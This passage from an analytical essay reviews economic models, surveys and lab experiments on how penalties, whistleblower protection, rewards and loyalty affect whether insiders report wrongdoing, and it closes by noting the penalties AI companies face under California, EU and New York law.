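This is a better reason for ignoring some tips than the danger of deterring too much, and some field evidence supports it. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues conducted a phone survey of workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, where economists write about their research on developing countries, 2,245 workers answered questions about their direct supervisors.

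For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a supervisor who saw a complaint couldn't be sure that the worker had made it. Reports rose from 1.5% to about 6% for physical harassment, from 1.8% to about 7% for sexual harassment, and from 9.9% to about 14% for threatening behaviour. The workers were victims answering a survey, and supervisors' penalties didn't change, so the experiment shows only that people speak up more when a report is harder to trace.

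### Fear of being the only accuser

A wrongdoer is more likely to retaliate when a report fails, because he keeps the power to do so. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, show how a heavy penalty can then make reports less reliable. In their model, an employer has two opportunities to break the rules, and a different employee observes each one. The employees decide separately whether to accuse him. A judge convicts if it is likely enough that the employer committed at least one offence, without having to say which.

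If the penalty is heavy, a single accusation can't be enough to convict. If it were, two accusations would make conviction certain, and the employer wouldn't commit any offence. The judge would then have no reason to believe an accuser. Conviction therefore takes two accusations, and the employer never commits more than one offence.

An employee who sees an offence can infer that her colleague probably saw nothing and is less likely to back her up, so she has more reason to keep quiet. An employee who saw nothing has more reason to accuse, because her colleague may have seen something. Accusations become unreliable evidence of guilt, and offences are common despite the heavy penalty.

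With a moderate penalty, one accusation is sometimes enough for the employer to be punished. The employer then has less to lose by committing a second offence, so an employee who sees one offence can expect her colleague to have seen another. Reports become more reliable and fewer employers offend, but those who do may commit both offences.

All of this depends on how the judge combines the accusations. If the judge considers each one separately and convicts only for a specific offence, neither employee needs the other's support, and a heavier penalty makes reports more reliable and offences rarer. Courts normally work this way, but a company deciding whether to dismiss a manager after several doubtful complaints may well add them together. The argument for a moderate penalty therefore applies better to companies than to courts.

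### More reports, but not more action

Governments usually tackle retaliation by protecting reporters, without changing the penalty for the original wrong. In Ercole's model of the NHS, an insider reports if the chance that managers accept the report is greater than

(P + c) / (B + P)

where P is the punishment for a rejected report, c is the cost of reporting whatever the outcome, and B is the benefit to the insider of an accepted report. If P is 30, c is 10 and B is 70, she needs a 40% chance of success. Protection that cuts P to 5 lowers this to 20%, so more insiders report. But if managers are certain to reject the report, protection only turns a silent insider into a rejected one, which is why Ercole would judge a policy by the number of validated investigations instead of the number of concerns raised.

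The argument needs a small correction. An insider who knows that managers will reject the report has no reason to make it, even with perfect protection, because reporting still lowers their payoff by c. Any extra reports must come from people who overestimate their chances, and they may stop reporting once they learn their actual chances.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested protection from dismissal in an experiment with students in Hamburg. In each round, an employer could gain 50 points by misbehaving at the expense of a third party. An employee who had no part in the misconduct could report it to a prosecutor, who decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40. In some sessions, an employee who made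 a report could not be dismissed, even if the report was false.

The researchers predicted that protection would lead to more reports, expose more misconduct and deter more employers. They also expected false reports from less productive employees, whom employers wanted to replace anyway.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct reported by less productive employees | 76% | 97% |
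| Misconduct reported by more productive employees | 64% | 89% |
| Innocent employers reported by less productive employees | 23% | 81% |
| Innocent employers reported by more productive employees | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection brought more reports, but prosecutors acted on fewer of them, and more misconduct went undetected. Employers misbehaved about as often as before towards less productive employees. The rate of misconduct rose from 42% to 56% when they had a more productive employee, though that could be due to chance.

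Much of the prosecutors' caution made financial sense. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer or ignoring a guilty one, 10 for investigating a guilty one, and nothing for leaving an innocent one alone. Investigating was therefore the better choice only if a report had more than a two-thirds chance of being true. The average report met that standard only without protection.

False reports don't explain everything, however. In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Few made false reports, and 76% of reports were true, but prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports, the same share as when any investigated report earned protection and only 54% were true. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how much they can learn from a protected reporter.

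The size of the fine helps to explain the lack of deterrence. An employer gained 50 points from misconduct and paid an average of 43 points in fines when 71% of misconduct was detected, or 37 when 62% was detected, so misconduct was profitable at both rates. At the lower rate, the fine would have to be at least 81 points to make misconduct unprofitable, so protection would probably deter more if the fine were heavier.

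But a heavier fine might also have provoked more retaliation. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who reported, although each dismissal cost the employer 10 points and came too late to avoid the fine. These employers seem to have acted out of anger, which the earlier condition does not include. A larger fine might have made them angrier, but the experiment could not test this because the fine was 60 in every version.

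The results were somewhat better when employers had no financial reason to replace less productive employees. Protection then reduced misconduct towards those employees from 50% to 32%. Prosecutors still investigated only 65% of reports with protection, compared with 94% without it.

Retaliation can also discourage reports when the retaliator gains nothing from it. In *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2013), Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues had students in India play officials who could demand a bribe for a service that the citizen was entitled to. Citizens who paid took part in the wrongdoing. When both sides could be fined, 25% of citizens reported the demand, according to ISBInsight, the magazine of the Indian School of Business. When citizens had immunity and could get their money back, 59% reported it, and the share of officials who demanded bribes fell from 38% to 24%.

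In another version, an official who escaped conviction could spend 50 rupees to take 150 from the citizen who had reported him. An official interested only in money would never do this, but citizens reported less often when officials could retaliate. Fear of retaliation can thus undo some of the benefit of leniency. The official's fine was always 250 rupees, so these results also don't show whether a heavier fine would have increased that fear.

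### Colleagues who shun the reporter

Colleagues uninvolved in the wrongdoing may also retaliate. Curtis, Robertson and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers*, ran two experiments in which participants imagined seeing one coworker steal and another report it. In both, participants were more willing to shun the person who reported the theft than the thief. Their moral judgement of each person's behaviour affected how much they liked that person, which affected whether they would shun them.

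People also shun reporters when real money is at stake. In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2013) let group members report others who lied for personal gain. In groups with fixed membership, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. Groups that could choose their members generally shunned people who had reported lies, even if nobody in the group was lying.

Other observers are kinder to reporters. Kellogg Insight (2024), the magazine of a US business school, describes an experiment in which 100 human-resources students read about employees whose friends had behaved immorally. The students rated employees who reported the friend as more moral and more hireable than those who kept quiet. In related research, participants were more suspicious of people who informed on an adversary, since the informers might only want to hurt someone they disliked. A reporter may therefore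 find it easier to impress a future employer than to be accepted by her current colleagues.

No study has tested whether a harsher penalty for the wrongdoer would make shunning worse. Curtis and colleagues varied how clear the company's policy was and how other people behaved, but not what happened to the thief. If the thief faced prison instead of a warning, reporting might seem cruel, and colleagues might like the reporter less. The police officers who were more inclined to stay silent when discipline seemed too harsh may have seen reporting in a similar way. But a severe penalty could also persuade colleagues that the theft was serious and the report justified. A simple test would keep the theft the same, vary the thief's punishment from a warning to prosecution, and ask participants how they would treat the reporter.

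Penalizing the company may provoke more resentment than penalizing an individual, because every colleague can lose a bonus or a job. Even colleagues who don't like the wrongdoer could be angry about that.

Some colleagues go further than shunning and file complaints to make the reporter look unreliable. In Ercole's model, this can make sense only if the benefit exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the extra harm that exposure would cause them. Suppose the benefit is 10 points and the extra harm is 100. With a 5% chance of exposure, a colleague who is confident that managers will believe the complaints may file them, but above 10% nobody would. Part of the benefit comes from keeping investigators away from the colleague's own conduct, so a lighter penalty for that conduct should make such complaints less attractive. If it cut the benefit to 4 points, even a 5% chance of exposure would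 prevent them.

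## Which insiders would respond to a lighter penalty?

A lighter penalty is most likely to gain reports from insiders who would otherwise stay silent to protect a close colleague, though they seem to be a small share of those who stay silent. It is most likely to lose reports from people who report because they want the wrongdoer punished. The main studies of insiders' motives didn't vary the penalty, so matching a motive to a part of the earlier formula involves some guesswork.

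### What known reporters wanted and feared

Beri and Baker took their 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, compared interviews and press reports, and marked a motive as unclear when they couldn't determine it from the sources. The table gives the number of cases and the closest part of the formula.

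| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear | Closest part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | 26 | 0 | 4 | aH, vS or m |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 | vS |
| Hope of payment from outside the organisation | 5 | 25 | 0 | bS |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | r(S)L |
| Fear of losing social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 | r(S)L or m |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | q |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | partly oS |
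| Worry about the effect on the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | kS |

So worry about the organisation had held back only 7% of these people. Much of what they did fear came true. At least 20% lost their jobs unfairly, and 13% received death threats.

The ten people with a grudge would be the most likely to lose interest in reporting if the penalty became lighter. But since 26 of the 30 people in the sample had a moral motive, at least six of these ten did too, and some of them might have reported anyway. Only four people in the sample used a legal process that might have paid them, so few could have lost a reward.

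The legal fears are weak evidence about insiders' own liability for the wrong. Intelligence was the most common industry in the sample, with a fifth of the cases, and people who reveal state secrets can go to prison for the disclosure itself. A lighter penalty for the original wrong would not reduce that risk.

### The insiders missing from the sample

Everyone in Beri and Baker's sample reported, so the cases can help us guess who might not have reported under a lighter penalty, but they don't include people who stayed silent and might have reported under one. The 7% figure could therefore be low even if concern for the employer were the most common reason for silence.

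Suppose 1,000 insiders know of wrongdoing and 500 of them report it. The table compares two imaginary workforces that produce identical reporters.

| | Concern for the employer makes no difference | Concern for the employer usually prevents a report |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders who worry about the employer | 70 | 300 |
| Of these, how many report | 35 | 35 |
| Insiders who don't worry | 930 | 700 |
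| Of these, how many report | 465 | 465 |
| Share of reporters who worry | 7% | 7% |
| Share of silent insiders who worry | 7% | 53% |

A researcher who interviewed only the reporters would get the same answer in both workforces, even though a penalty that spared the employer would persuade almost nobody to report in the first and might persuade up to 265 people in the second.

Beri and Baker knew about this problem and looked for information on colleagues who had kept quiet. They used what they found to judge the motives of those who reported, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish. The focus on famous cases may also exaggerate retaliation, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story.

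### Why observers stay silent

In 1992, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that hears employees' appeals and studies the civil service, surveyed federal employees for its report *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993). More than 13,000 answered. Of these, 18% had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year, and half of those had reported it to someone other than a friend, relative or coworker. The rest could choose several reasons for not reporting it.

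| Reason for silence | Share of silent observers | Would a lighter penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would be done | 59% | Probably not, and it could make reporting seem more pointless |
| Fear of retaliation | 33% | Only if managers with less to lose retaliate less |
| Not enough evidence | 15% | Slightly, if courts or managers then accept weaker proof |
| Didn't want to get coworkers or supervisors in trouble | 10% | Yes |
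| Not serious enough to report | 6% | Probably not |

About five of every 100 observers kept quiet at least partly to avoid getting someone in trouble. If a lighter penalty persuaded all five to report and deterred no other reports, the reporting rate would rise from 50% to 55%. The gain from this group would probably be smaller, because some of the five may also have feared retaliation or doubted that anyone would act. Persuading a tenth of those who feared retaliation would add fewer than two reports per 100 observers.

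These reasons can overlap. One employee commented that reporting a colleague would have exposed poor oversight by several layers of management, and that they could not risk the consequences for themselves and their supervisor. A lighter penalty for poor oversight might have made this employee more willing to report, even if the colleague's own penalty stayed the same.

These figures may understate how often people keep quiet to protect others, because "harm to the organisation" was not among the answers. A federal agency also doesn't go bankrupt or lay people off because of a fine, as a company might. Waste from a badly managed programme was the most common wrongdoing, named by 35% of observers as the most serious they had seen, and few people go to prison for that. Workers who see crimes with heavy penalties may be more inclined to protect others.

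*Caught Between Conscience and Career*, from the US watchdog group POGO, also describes fear of reprisal and a sense of futility as the main reasons people in all sectors stay silent about wrongdoing.

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board came closer to measuring loyalty in a 2010 survey with about 42,000 usable responses, but it asked everybody, including the large majority who had seen nothing wrong. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports that 36% of employees said possible harm to their agency's reputation would affect a decision to report to some or a great extent, and 33% said the same about the possibility of getting someone in trouble. More employees cited having enough proof (74%) and the belief that nothing would be done (54%).

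A third of employees expect to care about getting someone in trouble, yet only a tenth of people who had seen wrongdoing and stayed silent gave that as a reason. The surveys were 18 years apart and worded the question differently, but the gap makes sense if many people feel this concern and few stay silent because of it. A lighter penalty could persuade only those few to report.

The Board's 2010 survey also gives a rough idea of how many people care about punishment. Asked what would encourage them to report wrongdoing, 38% of respondents called it very important that the wrongdoers would be punished, compared with 91% for a danger to people's lives, 57% for the problem being corrected and 7% for a cash award. The question didn't specify how severe the punishment would be, so a reprimand might satisfy some of the 38%.

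Behaviour in the 1992 survey also fits the emphasis on harm. Observers reported 78% of dangers to public health or safety, but only 35% of cases of someone using an official position for personal benefit. People who report mainly to protect the public should be the least affected by the size of a penalty.

People are not very good at predicting their own reasons, though. Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes how the psychologists James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz analysed the same series of federal surveys. They found that moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal or feelings about the employer did. The article also describes a second study, of 150 people in many professions, in which participants underestimated how much concern for others and loyalty mattered and overestimated organisational factors. Loyalty may therefore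 keep more people silent than the 10% who said so.

### Loyalty to a colleague, a team or the public

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) ran five studies on the idea that reporting is fair but can feel disloyal. People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour. Experimental interventions, such as a short writing task, could also change how willing people were to report. In a newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues warn that five minutes of writing won't make government contractors leak secrets, but suggest that employers who want reports could emphasise fairness in their codes of ethics.

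Lighter penalties don't necessarily bring out loyal insiders or put off fair-minded ones. Some loyal people keep quiet because a friend would suffer, and their reluctance shrinks when the punishment does. Others see informing on a friend as a betrayal even if the friend gets only a warning. Their reluctance doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so it belongs with m in the formula instead of kS. Employees reported similar concerns in the 2010 survey, where 33% worried about getting someone in trouble and 32% worried that others would see them as disloyal. A smaller fine does little to ease the second worry.

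A lighter penalty can also make fair-minded insiders either more or less willing to report. Some want the wrongdoer punished in full. Others think the usual penalty is far too harsh, as some police officers thought of their agencies' discipline, and a lighter one would remove that objection.

Insiders' loyalties can also conflict with each other. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that insiders like Sophie Zhang, who worked at Facebook, have to choose between loyalty to a small group, such as their company, and loyalty to a larger one, such as the public. They suggest that employers can make reporting easier by drawing attention to the larger group. In the formula, this would raise the value of stopping the harm and perhaps lower k, even if the penalty stayed the same.

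The best evidence on loyalty at work comes from the 2,901 federal employees in the 2010 survey who knew of wrongdoing and either reported it or clearly kept it from anyone in authority. In *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, Bergemann and Aven (2023) compared how these employees described their team with whether they reported the wrongdoing. Overall, 54% did.

| Wrongdoer | Least cooperative teams | Most cooperative teams |
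|---|---|---|
| In the insider's own team | 61% reported | 48% reported |
| Outside the team | 42% reported | 59% reported |

People in close teams were less likely to report teammates but more likely to report outsiders, perhaps because they could count on their teammates' support if someone retaliated. Cause and effect might run the other way, since reporting a teammate could make a team less close. Bergemann and Aven therefore repeated the analysis without people who had met an unhappy or hostile reaction, then with only anonymous reporters, and the pattern remained. It also appeared in an experiment in which 294 working adults read about a close or a divided team and a wrongdoer inside or outside it.

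If a lighter penalty for an individual encourages reporting by easing loyalty, it should work best in the top right cell, where a close team is protecting one of its members. It could raise reporting there by roughly 13 points at most, the gap between close and divided teams, because part of the loyalty is probably unrelated to the penalty. In divided teams, where Bergemann and Aven think some reports come from rivalry or revenge, a lighter penalty could reduce reporting. A lighter penalty should have less effect when the wrongdoer is an outsider, because the team feels less loyalty to them.

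### Who reports when silence pays

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can see everyone who knew of the wrongdoing. Bartuli, Mir Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, paired 222 students in Paderborn, Germany, as managers and employees of an imaginary company. In each of 16 periods, each pair earned 10 points for a counting task, with six going to the manager and four to the employee. From the sixth period, the manager also received 10 points per period for a real charity that helps children in South Africa orphaned by HIV.

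The manager could keep the charity's money for the pair, which gave the employee four extra points per period. Only the employee could report this to headquarters. If they did, the charity received the money from that period on, and the pair had to work separately. The manager's pay for the task fell from six points to five and the employee's from four to three. I calculate from the rules that reporting at the first opportunity cost an employee nearly €7. Participants earned about €15 on average.

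Of the 111 managers, 88 took the money at least once, and 33 of their employees (38%) reported it. After the game, everyone answered questions on honesty-humility, the tendency to avoid cheating others and care little about getting rich. On a scale from one to five, employees who reported scored 3.4 on average, and those who stayed silent scored 3.0. Employees who scored one point higher were 37 to 45 percentage points more likely to report. The ten employees who reported immediately also scored highest on altruism, but those who reported later scored no higher than those who never did.

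The personality test had only eight questions on honesty-humility, and employees answered them after deciding whether to report, so the decision may have influenced their answers. Still, the result suggests that many employees who report are insensitive to the penalty. Honest employees probably feel worse about sharing stolen money and mind losing it less, and neither feeling depends on what happens to the manager. Employees who mainly want the money would stay silent even if the manager faced no penalty. The employees a lighter penalty could sway are probably between these extremes.

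The timing of the reports may help show which insiders would respond to a lighter penalty. Of the 15 employees who reported managers who had been taking the money since the sixth period, five reported immediately and ten waited until the eleventh period or later. By the eleventh, reporting cost the employee 29 points instead of 54 because fewer periods remained, and the manager's loss had fallen from 76 points to 41. The employees who waited may have wanted to lose fewer points themselves, disliked making their manager lose so many, or felt increasingly guilty. Bartuli and colleagues used the same rules in every session, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

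### How to find the marginal insider

To learn how many people a lighter penalty would bring forward, researchers need data on insiders who saw the same wrongdoing, including some who reported it and some who didn't. After a case becomes public, they could anonymously survey everyone who worked near it and ask those who stayed silent why they did, what penalty they had expected and for whom. The survey should list harm to a colleague, harm to the organisation and the feeling that reporting is a betrayal whatever the penalty as separate reasons.

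Such a survey would have to be large. The 2010 federal survey had 42,000 responses, of which about 1,300 came from silent observers. If a tenth of those observers were protecting someone, the group would number roughly 130, enough to describe as a whole but too few to split by type of wrongdoing or size of penalty.

Because people misjudge their own motives, researchers should also vary the penalty in an experiment. They could adapt Bergemann and Aven's by telling some participants that the wrongdoer faces a reprimand and others that the wrongdoer faces dismissal or prosecution. If loyal insiders stay silent because of what would happen to a colleague, the lighter penalty should raise reporting most when the wrongdoer belongs to a close team. If it makes no difference there, their loyalty probably keeps them silent even when the penalty is light.

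## What changes when the law pays for reports or fines silence?

Few federal employees said a cash award would be very important to them, but some awards are worth millions. Some laws also punish people who know of wrongdoing and say nothing. Rewards for reporting and penalties for silence can both change how insiders respond to the penalty for the original wrong. For example, a reward set as a share of that penalty, like the SEC's 10% to 30%, is smaller when the penalty is lighter.

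### A reward that grows with the penalty

Suppose an insider who took no part in a fraud would lose $100,000 in future earnings by reporting it, whether or not the company is penalized. The report has a 10% chance of leading to a penalty for the company, and the law would then pay the insider 20% of that penalty.

| Company's penalty | Reward if the report succeeds | Average reward | Career loss | Average gain |
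|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | −$80,000 |
| $10 million | $2 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | +$100,000 |

The insider breaks even at a penalty of $5 million, so cutting the penalty from $10 million to $4 million would remove the financial reason to report. An insider who dislikes risk would report only if the penalty were larger, because nine times out of ten reporting brings a damaged career and no money.

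The SEC pays awards only if the sanctions exceed $1 million, and it pays a percentage of the money it collects. A $1 million penalty would earn this insider nothing. A much larger penalty could also earn nothing if the company can't pay it. Since 2020 the SEC has normally paid the full 30% when that is $5 million or less and the insider has done nothing to reduce the award, such as delaying the report. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices derivatives markets, adopted a similar rule in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). These rules make the percentage more predictable, but the amount still depends on the penalty. Raising the insider's share from 20% to 30% would make up for at most a one-third cut in the penalty.

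Field evidence suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) cites a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where a law on defrauding the government offered rewards, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries also differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

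### How large should the reward be?

In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) finds that the smallest reward that deters wrongdoing rises with the wrongdoer's gain relative to the penalty. Suppose a company would gain $2 million from an offence. A $10 million penalty deters it if the chance of paying is above 20%, but a $4 million penalty does so only if the chance is above 50%. If every report succeeds, and insiders' personal costs of reporting are spread evenly from zero to $1 million, the reward has to be just over $200,000 with the larger penalty and just over $500,000 with the smaller one.

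When a reward is a fixed percentage of the penalty, a lighter penalty shrinks the reward, which weakens the incentive to report. At 5%, cutting the penalty from $10 million to $4 million would reduce the reward from $500,000 to $200,000, and the share of insiders who report would fall from half to a fifth.

The required reward also rises with how much the reporter stands to lose. Givati suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need more than a car worker close to retirement, because the young employee has more future jobs to lose. The required reward is also higher if true reports often fail. US regulators' rules for setting awards include none of these factors and look mainly at how useful the insider was. But in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) used a related model and found that the best reward doesn't always rise with the reporter's potential losses. One likely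 reason is that a reward large enough to persuade insiders with a great deal to lose would also attract false reports.

The reward should also stay below the penalty. If a company paid a $1 million fine and the insider received $1.5 million, a manager and an employee could commit an offence together, report it and share the $500,000 left over. A fixed reward therefore needs a separate limit, which a reward of 30% of the penalty does not.

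### Do insiders make penalties heavier?

Insiders may influence penalties as well as respond to them. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, by Call, Martin and colleagues, studied US cases over misleading company accounts and found heavier penalties where a whistleblower was involved. According to ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties*, the estimated penalty for the company was $30.5 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without. Prison sentences for employees were 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without.

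This doesn't prove that the insiders caused the difference, because large frauds may attract both more reports and larger penalties. The researchers controlled for things like how long the violation lasted and how far the share price fell, but these measures can miss much of what makes a fraud serious. In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the complaint came after regulators had started looking into the company. Most of the complaints went to an agency that handles retaliation claims, and the researchers couldn't see whether prosecutors ever used the information. A serious case might provoke more retaliation, and so more complaints, even if the insider's information didn't help prosecutors. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), the estimated gap in company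 penalties was $77 million instead of $22 million.

If even part of the effect is real, an insider who wants a reward gains from both a higher chance of a penalty and a larger one. But a loyal insider has more reason to fear reporting, since her evidence could add months to a colleague's sentence.

### Experiments with money and silence

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and Situational Determinants*, compared rewards for reporting with fines for silence in an experiment with 505 people in Germany. In groups of five, everyone started with 100 points. One member could raise their own and another member's points to 120 by cutting a third member's to 60. Someone who knew about this could pay 6 points to report it to the remaining member, who could then take points from the wrongdoer. Some versions gave reporters 10 or 50 points, and others took 10 or 50 points from people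 who stayed silent. In another, the instructions only said that people who knew had to report.

| Version | Everyone | Gained from the wrong | Unaffected | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Told to report | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 for silence | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
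| Fine of 50 for silence | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

Fines worked best, especially on people who had gained from the wrongdoing. But the game always fined silent witnesses, while a real regulator usually doesn't know who knew about the wrongdoing. With a fine of 50 and a reporting cost of 6, a witness who cares only about money will report if the chance of being caught is above 12%. With a fine of 10, the chance has to be above 60%. Fines for silence therefore suit people whose knowledge is on record, such as a safety officer who signed an inspection. They can also discourage someone who hesitated for a month from reporting at all, since a late report reveals the earlier silence.

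The rewards were fixed amounts that didn't depend on what the wrongdoer lost. Participants expected the wrongdoer to lose about 53 points with or without the small reward, so the money caused the jump from 33% to 77%.

In another experiment, with 364 people and no rewards or fines, Schmolke and Utikal varied whether the punisher had lost points, gained points or been unaffected by the wrongdoing. Witnesses expected a punisher who had lost points to take 75 from the wrongdoer, an unaffected one to take 57, and one who had gained to take 45. Among witnesses harmed by the wrongdoing, 76% reported to the punisher who had lost points, compared with 44% and 41% for the other two. Unaffected witnesses hardly responded to these differences. This fits the idea that victims report more when they expect a heavier penalty, though some may just have wanted to inform a fellow victim.

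Money may also change how others see reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) assigned 471 people in California the roles of managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could break the law to earn more for the firm, including its employees, at the public's expense. An employee could pay 5 points to report this, which cost the manager 14. In some versions the reporter received 10 points, and in some the public could send the reporter smiling or frowning faces. The public knew in only some versions that the crime had cost them money.

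| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, faces | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting in three of the four situations. Public judgement discouraged reports when the public didn't know it had lost anything, and encouraged them when the public did know and the reporter was paid. Butler and colleagues had expected payment to make reporters look greedy and so weaken the effect of public approval, but they found no sign of this. They could only guess why the reward failed when the public knew of its loss but could not respond. Each percentage comes from only 20 to 34 employees, so that failure could be partly due to chance.

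### When larger rewards backfire

A large reward can also lead managers to hide problems from employees. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Nan and Zheng in which a manager who finds a defect decides whether to tell an employee, who can either fix it or report it to a regulator. If a repair gains the company 10 points and a report loses it 40, the manager benefits from telling the employee only if the chance of a report is below 20%. A reward that raises this chance from 15% to 25% would therefore lead the manager to say nothing, and the defect would be neither reported nor fixed.

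Halving the company's loss from a report to 20 would raise the limit to 33%. If the reward stayed the same, the manager would go back to telling her and reports would resume. A lighter penalty can lead to more reports by making it safer for managers to share information. This is only theory, but *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a separate model, where stronger incentives reduce misconduct but lead managers to distort more of what they tell employees.

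Business groups worry instead that employees will skip the company's compliance office and go straight to the regulator for a reward. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, finds that this happens only when rewards are very large. In his model, an employee sees a crime coming and can report it internally, which makes it less profitable. If the company goes ahead anyway, she can report it to the regulator for a reward. With no reward, the company has no external report to fear, so an internal report achieves nothing. A moderate reward makes the threat of an external report believable and the internal report worth making. With a very large reward, she prefers to let the crime go ahead so that she can collect it.

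In Iwasaki's numerical example, the chance of an internal report peaks at 21% with a reward of 10 points. His formulas give 14% for a reward of 5 and zero for a reward of 18.5 or more. Existing rewards don't seem to be high enough to stop internal reporting. Iwasaki cites SEC figures showing that about 83% of the current and former employees who won awards had first raised the matter internally or believed that their supervisors or compliance office already knew.

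Rewards may also encourage false reports. In Buccirossi and colleagues' model, an employee who reports wins a reward if the court convicts the company and pays a sanction if it doesn't. Suppose a true report succeeds 80% of the time and a false one 20%. With a reward of 200 points and a sanction of 100, a true report earns 140 on average and a false one loses 40, so only honest employees report. If the company's penalty and the reward both become ten times as large, a false report earns 320 on average. The sanction would then have to exceed 500 to deter false reports, which is more than many employees could pay, so they argue for criminal penalties for fabrication.

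Retaliation makes the balance harder to strike. If it takes 150 points from the employee, an honest report with a reward of 200 leaves her 10 points worse off on average, so she keeps quiet. Courts may also demand stronger proof from a witness who stands to be paid, which lowers the chance that the case succeeds. Buccirossi and colleagues think that US programmes have avoided serious trouble with false reports, but that countries with unreliable courts might not. Even in the US, the volume of tips is a growing burden. Lawyers for whistleblowers say AI is producing a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026).

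### Would a fixed reward allow a lighter penalty?

If the insider's reward didn't depend on the penalty, a government could cut the penalty without cutting the reward. The table applies Iwasaki's formulas to his example, in which the penalty is 50 points and the reward is 10 points, or 20% of the penalty. It compares keeping the reward at 20% of the penalty with keeping it at 10 points.

| Penalty | Reward | Chance of an internal report | Chance of an external report if the crime happens | Chance of the crime |
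|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 (20%) | 7% | 38% | 90% |
| 25 | 10 (fixed) | 10% | 77% | 79% |
| 50 | 10 | 21% | 77% | 53% |
| 100 | 10 (fixed) | 13% | 77% | 20% |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Halving the penalty from 50 to 25 halves the chance of an external report if the reward is a percentage of the penalty, and leaves it unchanged if the reward is fixed. Crime rises either way because the company has less to lose. Internal reports fall even with a fixed reward, since a company that doesn't fear the regulator has little reason to listen. But when the penalty falls from 100 to 50, internal reports increase. At 100, the threat of an external report already prevents most crimes, so an internal report adds less.

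A fixed reward is practical because the money doesn't have to come from that case's penalty. The SEC pays awards from a fund filled with penalties from many cases. The fund paid out $170 million in fiscal year 2025 and ended the year with $319 million. It could cover full rewards in a few cases with light penalties, but cutting penalties in every case would eventually drain it. The rule that the reward must stay below the penalty also limits how far the penalty can fall.

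Even with a fixed reward, a lighter penalty would lose some insiders who want to see the company punished and may not care about money. Nobody has tested whether the reward would make up for this. Schmolke and Utikal varied the reward but left the punishment to other participants, and Butler and colleagues kept the manager's penalty at 14 points. An experiment that held the reward at 10 and varied the manager's penalty would show how many reports a lighter penalty loses. The evidence so far suggests only that a fixed reward would probably keep the insiders who report for money, and that the penalty could fall only as far as the government is willing to accept weaker deterrence.

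## What penalties could a report against an AI company lead to?

A report about dangerous work at an AI company could currently lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California, or up to 3% of the company's worldwide revenue in the European Union. New York's fines start in January 2027. State attorneys general can also sue under older laws that aren't specific to AI, as California's did in November 2026. These penalties fall on the company, so a colleague is unlikely to go to prison because of a report. Under these AI safety laws, companies aren't guaranteed a smaller fine for disclosing a violation, and insiders aren't paid for reporting one.

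### California

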